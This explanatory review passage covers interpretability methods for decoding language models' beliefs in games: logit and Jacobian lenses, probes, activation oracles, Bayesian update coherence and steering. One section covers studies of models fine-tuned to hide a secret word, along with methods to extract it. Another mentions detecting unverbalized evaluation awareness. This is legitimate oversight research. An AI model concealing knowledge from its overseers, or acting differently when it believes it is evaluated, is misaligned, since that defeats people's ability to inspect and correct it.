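| clinton | (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| lincoln | (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) | 1.7 | 0.16 |

The score for "obama" is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.9, and a softmax turns the three scores into shares. If the readout covered the whole vocabulary, a common word such as "the" might score 5.0. Among these four words, the share for "the" would then be 82% and the share for "obama" 10%. Restricting the readout to the candidates removes such words, but the shares still sum to 1 even if the activations contain nothing about presidents.

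A word's share need not match how often that word is correct, even though the shares look like a posterior. For example, doubling the activation vector would raise the share of "obama" to 0.72 without changing the ranking. Models rescale their activations to a fixed length before the final step, but this does not calibrate the shares.

The logit lens also assumes that middle layers encode words along the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption by training a linear correction for each layer, so that its readout matches the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They measured how small changes to a middle-layer vector affect the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged these effects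 over a thousand ordinary text prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of a word w is

score(w) = u_w · (J h),

where h is the activation vector and u_w is the word's output vector. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers. The tuned lens tended to show the model's eventual output and miss the unspoken steps before it. In a game, it would show the model's next move instead of the belief behind it.

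### What a model can put into words

The J-lens is designed to find content that a model could report. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output. When they swapped the soccer direction in the activations for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A trained probe can use the whole activation vector, including the large part that hardly affects what the model reports. This may be one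 reason a decoded belief can be more accurate than a stated one.

Some information guides the output without appearing in the lens. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties in the activations changed the reported count to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

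A model could adjust to an opponent who favours A even if no word for that habit appears in the lens. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an estimate. Asking the model what it believes may also put the information into a form it can report, so the activations behind a stated belief can differ from those behind a move.

Numbers may be a weak point for vocabulary readouts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts across prompts about countries, months, animals and number words, and the swaps worked worst for number words. They suggest that the model either handles small integers outside the reportable part of its activations or encodes them along directions that the J-lens misses. The J-lens can pick up some numbers, and it showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But poker cards numbered 1 to 20 could still be hard to read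 this way, and no single token corresponds to a strategy such as playing A with probability 0.63.

A high rank can also reflect association instead of belief. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens output already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A few animals later, nearly the whole 80-word list ranked in the top 25, including words the model had not yet read. In The Chameleon, all 16 candidates belong to one category, so several of them could rank high because the model has recognized the category.

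### The secret word in The Chameleon

Sobotka and colleagues used a vocabulary projection for only one of their five main targets, the word that the chameleon has to infer from the other players' clues. They projected the model's activations onto its embeddings of the 16 candidate words (the vectors that represent those words in the model), normalised the scores, and took the highest-scoring word as the guess. This beat random guessing but did worse than asking the model for the word.

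They say they did not train a classifier because secret words, unlike cards, have no order. But multinomial logistic regression does not require ordered categories, and they used it themselves for the chameleon's identity, which has no natural order either. The changing word lists are a better reason. With only one game per word, a classifier with a separate output for every word would be tested on words that had almost never been the answer in training.

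A trained readout could still handle new words if it learned one matrix for all of them, in place of J in the formula above. Sobotka and colleagues say that predicting the words directly would require much more expressive probes, which would be harder to interpret. The J-lens provides a single matrix for all words without labelled games, so repeating the test with it would show how much of the poor result comes from the simpler projection.

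The timing of the readout also puts it at a disadvantage. The researchers record the activations when the model is about to give a clue, such as "Textiles", so projecting them onto the vocabulary may partly show that clue. When the researchers ask for the secret word, that word is the model's next output. The stated belief is also a projection onto the vocabulary, but the model makes it after all its layers have run and in response to a question about the secret word.

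Many candidates, such as "industrial revolution", consist of several tokens, and Sobotka and colleagues do not explain how they gave each phrase a single embedding. They also don't say whether they used the vectors that represent input tokens or those that score output tokens, which are separate in many models. They searched over layers to find the best one, so the readout isn't entirely free of labels. For gpt-oss, they chose layer 5, the earliest available. Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in the first third of their models' layers, so it may be that no layer of gpt-oss gave a clear signal.

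The result is therefore weak evidence of what the chameleon has inferred. One simple check would apply the same readout to the other players, who have been told the word. If the readout often fails to find a word that the prompt states, its failure on the chameleon is uninformative. A second check would score each candidate word by its embedding's similarity to the clues' embeddings, without using the model's layers. Only accuracy above this baseline would suggest that the model had inferred the word. Steering along the same word directions also had no effect beyond chance, which Sobotka and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the readout.

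The secret word is the only target whose readout was not trained on labelled games, and the only one where the model's stated belief did better than the readout. Part of the probes' advantage on the other targets may therefore come from the labels, although a poor readout for the secret word could produce the same pattern.

### Secrets that a model has learned to keep

Researchers have tested vocabulary readouts more directly by training models to hide a word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy has a different secret word and gives hints about it, but never confirms a guess, even a correct one. The secret word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so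 each model could learn it only from the hints it was trained to produce.

To recover the word, the researchers averaged the logit lens's probabilities at layer 32 over all the tokens in a response. They discarded any word the model had used and took the highest-ranked remaining word. They also tried a sparse autoencoder and several methods that use only the model's text.

| Method | Correct on a single response | Correct at least once in ten |
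|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the answer for the model, after three turns of play | 57.5% | 70% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 12% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 35% | 55% |

The lens selects from the whole vocabulary, so even 16.5% is far above chance, and it finds words that the model doesn't reveal when asked. But a second model, Gemma 3 12B, did much better from the hints alone. Even with up to 50 guesses, five for each of ten responses, the lens did worse than Gemma 3 did with ten. Cywiński and colleagues expect guessing from the output to work less well when a model hides something more complex, such as an objective.

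The hints also make the lens's score harder to interpret. A model describing a smile may activate "smile" because of the description, whether or not it is keeping a secret. Running the original Gemma 2 on the same hints would show how often this happens.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) covers Taboo and two other kinds of secret: a side constraint encoded in the prompt and the user's gender. One of its direct test questions asks the model which gender it has associated with the user.

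A kept secret differs from a belief about hidden information in a game. Each Taboo model inferred its word during training, and the word stayed the same in every conversation. The model has no evidence to weigh during play and no doubt to represent, so the right readout gives one word a probability of 1. The chameleon has to estimate the secret word from a few clues, and several words may remain plausible. A method that recovers Taboo words could therefore miss a belief split between two candidates, or report only the stronger one. In poker, the corresponding difference is between reading a player's own card and reading its estimate of an opponent's card.

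### Asking a second model about the activations

Vocabulary projections return isolated words, but a language model can also describe activations in sentences or answer questions about them. In Patchscopes, an early method of this kind, researchers copy an activation vector into a model's processing of a second prompt, which is written so that the model's continuation describes what the vector encodes. This requires no training, but it depends on the model being able to interpret a vector from a different context.

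LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Earlier versions had narrow purposes, such as answering questions about a model's system prompt or describing the model's beliefs about a user. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) broadened the training in *Activation Oracles* to produce models that take arbitrary questions.

An activation oracle is a copy of the original model with a small set of extra trained weights. The researcher saves activation vectors from the original model and adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, which are followed by a question in ordinary words. The training data combine LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and examples where the oracle predicts the text before or after the activations it receives. This training requires no labelled games, so a researcher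 could save activations while the model plays a poker hand and ask the oracle which card the model thinks its opponent holds.

The oracle's answers are hard to interpret because the oracle may be able to work them out itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. In the two-type game, it could recover the actions and the two stated strategies, then infer the opponent's type from them. A linear probe cannot make this inference when the strategies change from game to game.

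Oracles can also miss information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares several oracles for Qwen3-8B trained with the same procedure, except that the training activations came from either the original model or one taught to keep a Taboo word secret. According to the subtitle, the result was "concept-specific blind spots". An oracle's training may therefore be the reason it finds no trace of a concept.

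Oracles can give graded answers as well as sentences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment" and comparing the scores of the two words. The researchers average the results over both orders of the options, because the oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last. For a game, the options could be the two opponent types. If type 2 scores 1.6 higher than type 1 in one order and 0.4 higher in the other, the average difference of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for type 2. This probability measures the strength of the oracle's answer and may differ from the probability that the playing model assigns.

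### How these readouts compare with trained probes

| Readout | Training data | How it can mislead | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled games | Computes the estimate from a stored history | Yes, fitted to the true outcomes |
| Logit lens | None | Shows associated words or the next output | Over listed candidates, uncalibrated |
| J-lens | Ordinary text without labels | Misses contents that no single token names | Over listed candidates, uncalibrated |
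| Activation oracle | Questions and answers about other text | Invents an answer or works it out from reconstructed text | From a forced choice, uncalibrated |

The risk of invented content is greatest for the oracle, because it can produce a fluent, plausible answer whatever the activations contain. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question about activations from an unrelated game. If the answer stays the same, it probably comes from the question or from general poker knowledge. A vocabulary projection cannot produce an invented explanation, but it always ranks some word first. Repeating the projection on unrelated games shows which candidates score highly everywhere, and subtracting each candidate's average score corrects for this without labels.

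Researchers could then use a small number of labelled games to make the probabilities more meaningful. They would divide all the scores by a single number, called a temperature, before the softmax, and choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on those games. In the example with three presidents, a temperature of 2 lowers the share of "obama" from 0.54 to 0.44. The ranking of the words stays the same, so the labels affect only how confident the readout is.

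## How decoded and stated beliefs change with new evidence

A player who sees an opponent act should revise its estimate of the hidden information, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Researchers can test a language model on this by reading its belief before and after each new action. They don't need to know the full posterior, because the correct change in log-odds doesn't depend on the player's prior belief.

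### The size of a Bayesian update

Let z and z′ be two possible values of a latent variable, such as two types of opponent, and let o be a new observation. The odds form of Bayes' rule is

P(z | o, past) / P(z′ | o, past) = [P(o | z, past) / P(o | z′, past)] × [P(z | past) / P(z′ | past)].

Taking logarithms and subtracting the old log-odds from both sides gives

new log-odds − old log-odds = ln [P(o | z, past) / P(o | z′, past)].

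The right-hand side is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours z over z′.

In the two-type game, as shown earlier, an A should raise the log-odds of type 2 by 0.81 and a B should lower them by 0.67. Suppose a decoded belief in type 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after an A. The correct new belief is 0.69. The log-odds rose by 0.41, about half as much as they should have. A belief that starts at 0.90 should rise to 0.95 after an A, which is a smaller change in probability but the same change in log-odds.

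This comparison does not depend on the old belief, so it cannot detect a bad starting point. A player who began with an unjustified probability of 0.01 for type 2 and then updated perfectly would pass.

Kamel and colleagues predicted that beliefs decoded from a poker model would change by roughly the log-likelihood ratio of each new action. With a linear probe, the log-odds are the difference between two scores. If the same probe serves every round, the decoded update is

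(w₂ − w₁) · (h_t − h_{t−1}),

where h_t is the activation vector after round t, and w₁ and w₂ are the probe's weights for the two types. The test therefore measures how far one more action moves the activations along a single direction.

### Correlation and slope

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient, the correlation between a model's updates and the updates that Bayes' rule predicts. The model itself supplied the priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations, so a model with mistaken ideas about the evidence could still score well if it applied them consistently. Across five model families, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of parameter count and with scores on common benchmarks.

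Sobotka and colleagues extended the coefficient to decoded beliefs. In the matrix games, they took the likelihoods from the strategies in the prompt, so the expected updates are correct and not just consistent with the model's own beliefs. They also fitted a line to the observed updates against the expected ones and reported its slope. The table shows why both the coefficient and the slope are needed, using invented players in the two-type game and assuming that A and B are equally common.

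| Player | Update after A | Update after B | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | +0.81 | −0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves half as far | +0.41 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on average but erratic | +1.81 or −0.19 | +0.33 or −1.67 | 0.59 | 1 |

The correlation misses the second player's fault, and the slope misses the third's. The two are linked by

slope = correlation × (spread of observed updates / spread of expected updates).

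A slope below 1 therefore does not prove that a player's updates are too small. If the correlation is low enough, the slope can be below 1 even when the updates are much too large.

### Coherence declines over a game

Sobotka and colleagues calculated both numbers at each step of 800 matrix games, 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 games of The Chameleon. The latent variable was the opponent's type in the matrix games, an opponent's card in poker and the chameleon's identity in The Chameleon.

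In early rounds, decoded beliefs were much more coherent than stated ones. Both became less coherent as the games went on, especially the decoded beliefs. Their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, the slope for decoded beliefs began near 1 and later fell below 1. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly under-reacts to new evidence, rather than updating in the wrong direction. Updates also shrank in the other games and models, and coherence still declined when they presented the matrix games and The Chameleon as business problems.

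In the matrix games, each prompt contains the whole history, so the model can "update" by estimating the opponent's type afresh rather than by revising an earlier belief. The decline means that one more action changes the estimate less reliably when the list of actions is longer, but errors do not necessarily build up from round to round.

Sobotka and colleagues tested three closed models, which provided only stated beliefs, in 500 matrix games. Coherence and slope declined in all three, but more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering. Sobotka and colleagues take this as a sign that updating improves as models improve. The reasoning itself may matter more, since coherence and slope declined faster in GPT-5.4 mini, which came out after GPT-5 but answered without reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini is also a smaller model, so running one model with and without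 reasoning would be a better test.

### Other explanations for the decline

The correlation could fall even with a very accurate probe. In the two-type game, the ideal log-odds are either 0.81 or −0.67 after one round, but after 15 rounds they are about six times as spread out. If the probe's typical error is a fixed fraction of that spread, it also becomes about six times as large, while each new action still adds only 0.81 to the ideal log-odds or subtracts 0.67.

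Suppose the probe's typical error is a fifth of the spread in the ideal log-odds at every round, so that the probe explains about 96% of their variance. If its errors are independent from one round to the next, the correlation falls from 0.94 at round 2 to 0.62 at round 10 and 0.49 at round 15. Real errors are probably similar in consecutive rounds, because the prompts differ by only one line, and this would make the decline smaller. The same argument applies to stated beliefs, whose errors may also grow with the amount of evidence.

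Random error of this kind lowers the correlation but not the slope. The slope could fall if the activations encode the share of A's instead of the total evidence. In the two-type game, the ideal log-odds after t rounds are

t × (1.48 × share of A's − 0.67).

A linear probe cannot multiply the share by t, so a single probe for all rounds has to use one fixed scale. One more A changes the share about half as much at round 10 as at round 5, so the slope would be half as steep. If the random error stayed constant, the correlation would fall too. A model could therefore appear to under-react even if it stored both the share and the number of rounds and combined them correctly in a later step.

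Training the probe can also flatten the slope. A penalty on large weights shrinks the probe's log-odds. Noise in the activations does too, because the cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes, which favors less extreme log-odds. With one probe for all rounds, this shrinkage would lower the slope from the start, but Llama's early slope is about 1. With a separate probe for each round, the shrinkage could increase over time, because the later log-odds are larger and require larger weights. Sobotka and colleagues do not specify which they used.

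Training a separate probe for each round with only a weak penalty could separate these explanations. If the slope returned to 1, a fixed scale or the penalty would explain the decline. A problem with the probes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stated beliefs also became less coherent, and they involve no trained probe.

Even if the decline is real, under-reacting late in a matrix game may matter little for play. A player who gives type 2 a probability of 0.93 should move to 0.97 after another A. A player who moves only to 0.95 has made less than half the correct update, but would still give the next action a 0.613 chance of being A, instead of 0.619. The error would matter more against an opponent who changed strategy mid-game, which these opponents never did.

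### Where the likelihoods come from

In poker and The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues had to take the likelihoods from the playing model's own probabilities, as described earlier for poker.

These probabilities may be the wrong reference. The models played at temperature zero, so they always chose their most probable output. Suppose an opponent with an 18 gives "bet 15" a probability of 0.55 and "check" 0.45, while with a 5 the two probabilities are reversed. After a bet of 15, the expected update in favour of the 18 is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. But an opponent who always takes the more probable action bets with the 18 and checks with the 5, so the bet rules out the 5. A probe trained on the actual hands could learn this and be measured as less coherent even though its update is correct.

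In The Chameleon, each clue is evidence mainly about the player who gave it. An ordinary player does not know who the chameleon is, so a clue from player 3 should not change the odds between players 1 and 2. Three of the six pairs of players exclude the speaker, and the correct update for each is zero. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the likelihoods by prompting the speaking model to assume that a particular player was the chameleon. If that prompt told an ordinary player who the chameleon was, the model could choose its clue using information that no real speaker has.

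Errors in the expected updates flatten the slope as well as lowering the correlation, because the fitted line treats the expected updates as exact. The analysis also appears to include games that Sobotka and colleagues used to train the probes, since the 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 Chameleon games are the complete data sets. A probe that had memorized an opponent's card could assign it a high probability throughout a hand, whatever the betting. The decline in the matrix games is more reliable, because the expected updates there come directly from the prompt and the 800 games match the size of the test set.

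### Which past actions the activations retain

A model could also underreact to new evidence because it gives too much weight to old evidence. Sobotka and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how quickly their probes learned to recover individual past actions from Llama's round 15 activations. The probes needed only about 20 passes through the training data to recover the first and last actions, and needed the most for actions from the middle rounds. The researchers compare this U-shaped pattern to human memory, since people also tend to remember the first and last items in a list best.

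They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The activations varied more along directions that matched the opponent's first action than along those that matched the opponent's type, even though the type is more useful for choosing a move.

Both results show how strongly the activations encode an action, which may differ from how much the action affects the model's belief or its next move. A probe learns quickly when the two possible actions produce a large difference in the activations, whether or not later layers use that difference. Sobotka and colleagues note that variance does not prove causal influence.

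Poor recovery of the middle actions is also ambiguous. The model may have forgotten those rounds, or it may have combined them into a count, which would also make the individual actions hard to recover. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the count would keep everything the model needs, because only the numbers of A's and B's matter.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit the pattern by cooperating at first, deviating in the middle rounds and cooperating again near the end, but they did not test this. A direct test would change one action in the prompt from B to A and measure the effect on the decoded belief and the next move. In the two-type game, the change should raise the log-odds of type 2 by 1.48, whichever round is changed. A larger effect for rounds 1 and 15 than for round 8 would show that the model gives those rounds too much weight.

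### Stated beliefs in two-player poker

Ilanyan and Jain found a different failure in Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs about poker hands. The model did change these beliefs after new actions, but the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the Bayesian ones and were three to six times too large. They were nearly the same size whether the evidence was strong or weak.

If "too large" refers to the spread of the updates, the formula above gives a slope between 0.06 × 3 ≈ 0.2 and 0.06 × 6 ≈ 0.4, which would look like under-reaction on a graph of slopes alone. Adding the spread to Sobotka and colleagues' results would show whether the late updates are small or just erratic.

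The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the Bayesian reference. Ilanyan and Jain describe this as neglecting the base rate, which is how common such hands are before any betting. A coherence coefficient would not reflect an error in the starting belief, however large, so studies of updating also need to score the beliefs themselves.

### A hidden piece that can change

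In all these games, the hidden information stays the same throughout. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which it can change. Each player has one royal piece, and the opponent wins by capturing it. The king is royal at first, but a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece. On every turn, Joshi asked the model for a move and for the probabilities that particular enemy pieces were royal, and later checked the probabilities against the game's record.

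Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more likely than not to be royal, and only one of those pieces was royal. Other models were right more often, ranging from 2 of 14 captures for GPT-5 mini to 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these samples are small.

Joshi also calculated the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On captures, Flash-Lite scored 0.145, compared with 0.020 for a uniform guess across the remaining enemy pieces. The uniform guess's low score implies that captures rarely took the royal piece. The opponent was a simple program that tended to hide royal status on well-defended pieces, so the pieces that were easy to capture were seldom royal.

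The task may also have been nearly impossible. The opponent usually changed its royal piece at random times, and once the rules no longer determined the answer, Joshi found no predictor that reliably beat the uniform guess, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. With so little evidence, the model should have given every piece a low probability, so the result shows severe overconfidence but not a failure to use available evidence.

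The size of the problem also depended on the test's set-up. Joshi's *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) repeated the test on new games, using both the original set-up and a rebuilt one. The table gives the model's squared error on the pieces it named, minus the error of the uniform guess, so positive values are worse than uniform.

| Model and set-up | Games | Difference from uniform | 95% interval |
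|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, original | 100 | +0.053 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rebuilt, same day | 100 | +0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rebuilt, separate run | 150 | +0.024 | 0.011 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rebuilt | 150 | −0.013 | −0.016 to −0.011 |

In the rebuilt version, Joshi asked for the move and the belief separately and turned on a medium level of reasoning, among other changes. All the changes were made together, so the study cannot show which mattered. Gemini 3.7 Flash narrowly beat the uniform guess. However, this score covers only the pieces a model chooses to name and does not directly penalise leaving out the royal piece, so the sign of each result is more informative than its size.

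Before settling on this format, Joshi asked Flash-Lite for a probability for every enemy piece. Changing only the order in which the prompt listed the pieces moved the stated belief by an average total variation distance of 0.18. That is almost as much as the first A should move a belief in the two-type game (0.19), so researchers need to repeat the question with the pieces in different orders before they interpret a change as a response to new evidence.

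### Coin flips and movie ratings

Simpler tasks make it possible to calculate the correct belief exactly. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on a coin of unknown bias. The models saw 100 flips and had to predict the next flip after each one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after n heads in t flips is

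(n + 1) / (t + 2).

Three heads in four flips give 4/6, or 0.67, and 75 heads in 100 flips give 76/102, or 0.75.

The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. Some of the error came from how the flips were presented, and smaller models in particular could give visibly different predictions when they received all the flips in one prompt instead of one at a time in a conversation.

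The larger models may be less overconfident than they appear because of how the question was asked. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict heads or tails and used the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, predicting heads every time gives the most correct predictions. A model that does this gives "heads" a probability near 1 even if it estimates the bias perfectly. The stated beliefs about cards that Sobotka and colleagues measured have the same weakness, since they come from the probabilities of answers to a question about the most likely card.

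This could also explain why large models seem to overreact to coins but under-react late in matrix games. Once one answer is clearly the best, its probability is already too close to 1, and new evidence moves it too little.

BayesBench also includes a task whose latent variable resembles the opponent's type. The model receives 50 ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types, then estimates the type and predicts the user's rating of another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. The Bayesian reference used each type's full distribution of ratings, whereas the models received only the averages, so some gap between the models and the reference was unavoidable.

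In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether they matched a known posterior. They found that the models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs in context. They also argue that current models could already make complex belief updates if they had suitable tools. For example, a model that can run a short program only has to identify the likelihoods, and the program can do the arithmetic.

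### Beliefs during written reasoning

A model's belief can also change while it reasons in writing, without new evidence. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma example described earlier, the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy settled on the right answer as the model wrote. The history of play stayed the same, so the log-likelihood ratio between one sentence and the next was zero, and an ideal reasoner's belief would not have changed. The decoded belief changed because the model was working through evidence it already had.

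Researchers cannot calculate the coherence coefficient here, because a correlation requires expected updates that vary. They could instead calculate the log loss of the decoded belief after each sentence, over many games. In the two-type game, they could also compare the decoded belief with the posterior. After A, B, A, the posterior probability of type 2 is 0.72, so useful reasoning should bring the decoded belief closer to that value. Reasoning that takes it to 0.95 would make the model overconfident.

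Sobotka and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated beliefs about the opponent's strategy in its reasoning. Once a model has written that the opponent is probably type 2, a probe can detect those words in the activations without finding any separate estimate. A predictor trained only on the text written so far would provide a baseline. The probe adds information if it identifies the type before the text states it, or if it still predicts type 2 after the model has written that type 1 is more likely.

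GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are closed models, so researchers cannot check whether their decoded beliefs also stay coherent for longer. Qwen3 and gpt-oss can reason in writing too, but Sobotka and colleagues instructed them to answer with only a move. Researchers could test whether written reasoning slows the decline in decoded beliefs by letting these models reason first and reading the belief just before the move.

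## Does the decoded belief guide the move?

An accurate decoded belief may have no effect on what the model plays. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the belief and checking whether the move changes, or by comparing the move with the best response to the belief. Sobotka and colleagues did both and concluded that the models they tested make poor use of their beliefs. The researchers call this failure the belief-action gap.

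### Information that a model encodes but does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed an early causal test using BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property of each word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's activations. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until a classifier could do no better than guess the most common value. If BERT uses the property, its word predictions should then get worse. Removing any directions can make predictions worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

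| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common value | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| Word prediction before removal | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Word prediction after removal | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Word prediction after removing random directions | 89.7% | 93.8% |

A probe can find where phrases start from BERT's activations, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information when it can see the words in its input. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. But when BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

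A probe could read an opponent's strategy from a layer even if nothing later in the model uses that information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable variable may have no causal connection to the output, and therefore treats a readout combined with steering as a stricter test than either alone.

### Steering towards a different belief

Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while each model chose its move. This pushed the decoded belief towards a different opponent strategy in the matrix games, a higher opposing card in poker, and a different secret word in The Chameleon.

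They compared the steered play with what they call the contrast, the model's play when the latent variable really had the target value. In poker, for example, the contrast is how the model plays when the opponent holds a strong card and bets accordingly. They tried multiplying the vector by 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and chose the multiplier that brought play closest to the contrast, measured by total variation distance on 50 separate trials.

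Steering brought the models' play closer to the contrast in about 70% of 300 matrix-game trials, where chance is 50%. Chance alone would move a score by about three percentage points over 300 trials, so this effect is real. In poker, steering brought gpt-oss's play closer in about 50% of trials. Scores in The Chameleon were also at chance, but steering there relied on the weak word readout.

These percentages show how often steering helped, not how much. Suppose a model plays A with probability 0.80 without steering and 0.40 in the contrast. Steering that lowers this probability to 0.79 counts as a success, just as lowering it to 0.40 would. Lowering it to 0 counts as no improvement, because 0 is as far from 0.40 as 0.80 is.

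Steering also gives the model no reason to change its move in games where one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one of the printed prompts, A gives the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's action, while B gives 9.6 or 7.9. If all payoffs are independent and uniformly random, half of the games have such an action. A success rate of 50% in those games and 90% in the others would average 70%, so the overall score could hide a strong effect in the games where beliefs matter.

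The contrast can also differ from the steered run in more than the belief. An opponent with a strong card may bet more, which changes the size of the pot and the amount needed to call. A steered model that fully accepted the new belief would still face the original bets, so it might be right to play differently.

The true history also stays in the prompt. In Llama and Qwen3, the edit to the opponent's strategy came as early as layer 10, so attention in later layers can bring in the same history again and partly undo the edit.

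### Controls for steering

A null result from steering is uninformative without evidence that the steering method works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned a check for this in advance, which was that steering at the point where a model gives its answer should change the answer. Steering changed the answer in none of 400 cases, and the researchers drew no conclusion from their steering experiment. A similar check for poker would steer the model's estimate of its own card, which should affect its bets. If it did not, a failure to change the model's play by steering its estimate of the opponent's card would be uninformative.

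A positive steering result needs a comparison with other directions, because any large push may change the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a direction that predicts whether its answers are correct. Accuracy changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two ends of the steering range, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction. Sobotka and colleagues compare their scores with 50% but report no results for random directions. A random push could also move the score above or below 50%, for example by weakening a preference for one letter, so this control would make the 70% easier to interpret.

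The best direction for reading a variable may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation vector is (s + n, n), where s is +1 if the opponent favours A and −1 if the opponent favours B, and n is unrelated variation. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first and recovers s exactly. But switching the opponent's preference changes only the first number. If later layers use only that number, a push of length 1 along the probe's weights moves it by 0.71, while a push of the same length along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of opponent moves it by 1.

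Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. They calculated their directions from a formula instead of training probes, so the percentages do not carry over directly to games. The choice of direction does not always matter. In Karvonen's chess experiment, the averaged skill vector and the probe's weights raised the win rate by almost the same amount.

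A probe's direction can also include features the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for a Gemma model into features. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model used. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

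### The payoff from acting on the decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how much more the models could have won by acting on their decoded beliefs. In 1,000 matrix games, they calculated the best response to the decoded strategy and its average payoff against the real opponent. They compared that payoff with the payoff from the model's own play, using the probabilities it assigned to A and B. Across the three models, the best response earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

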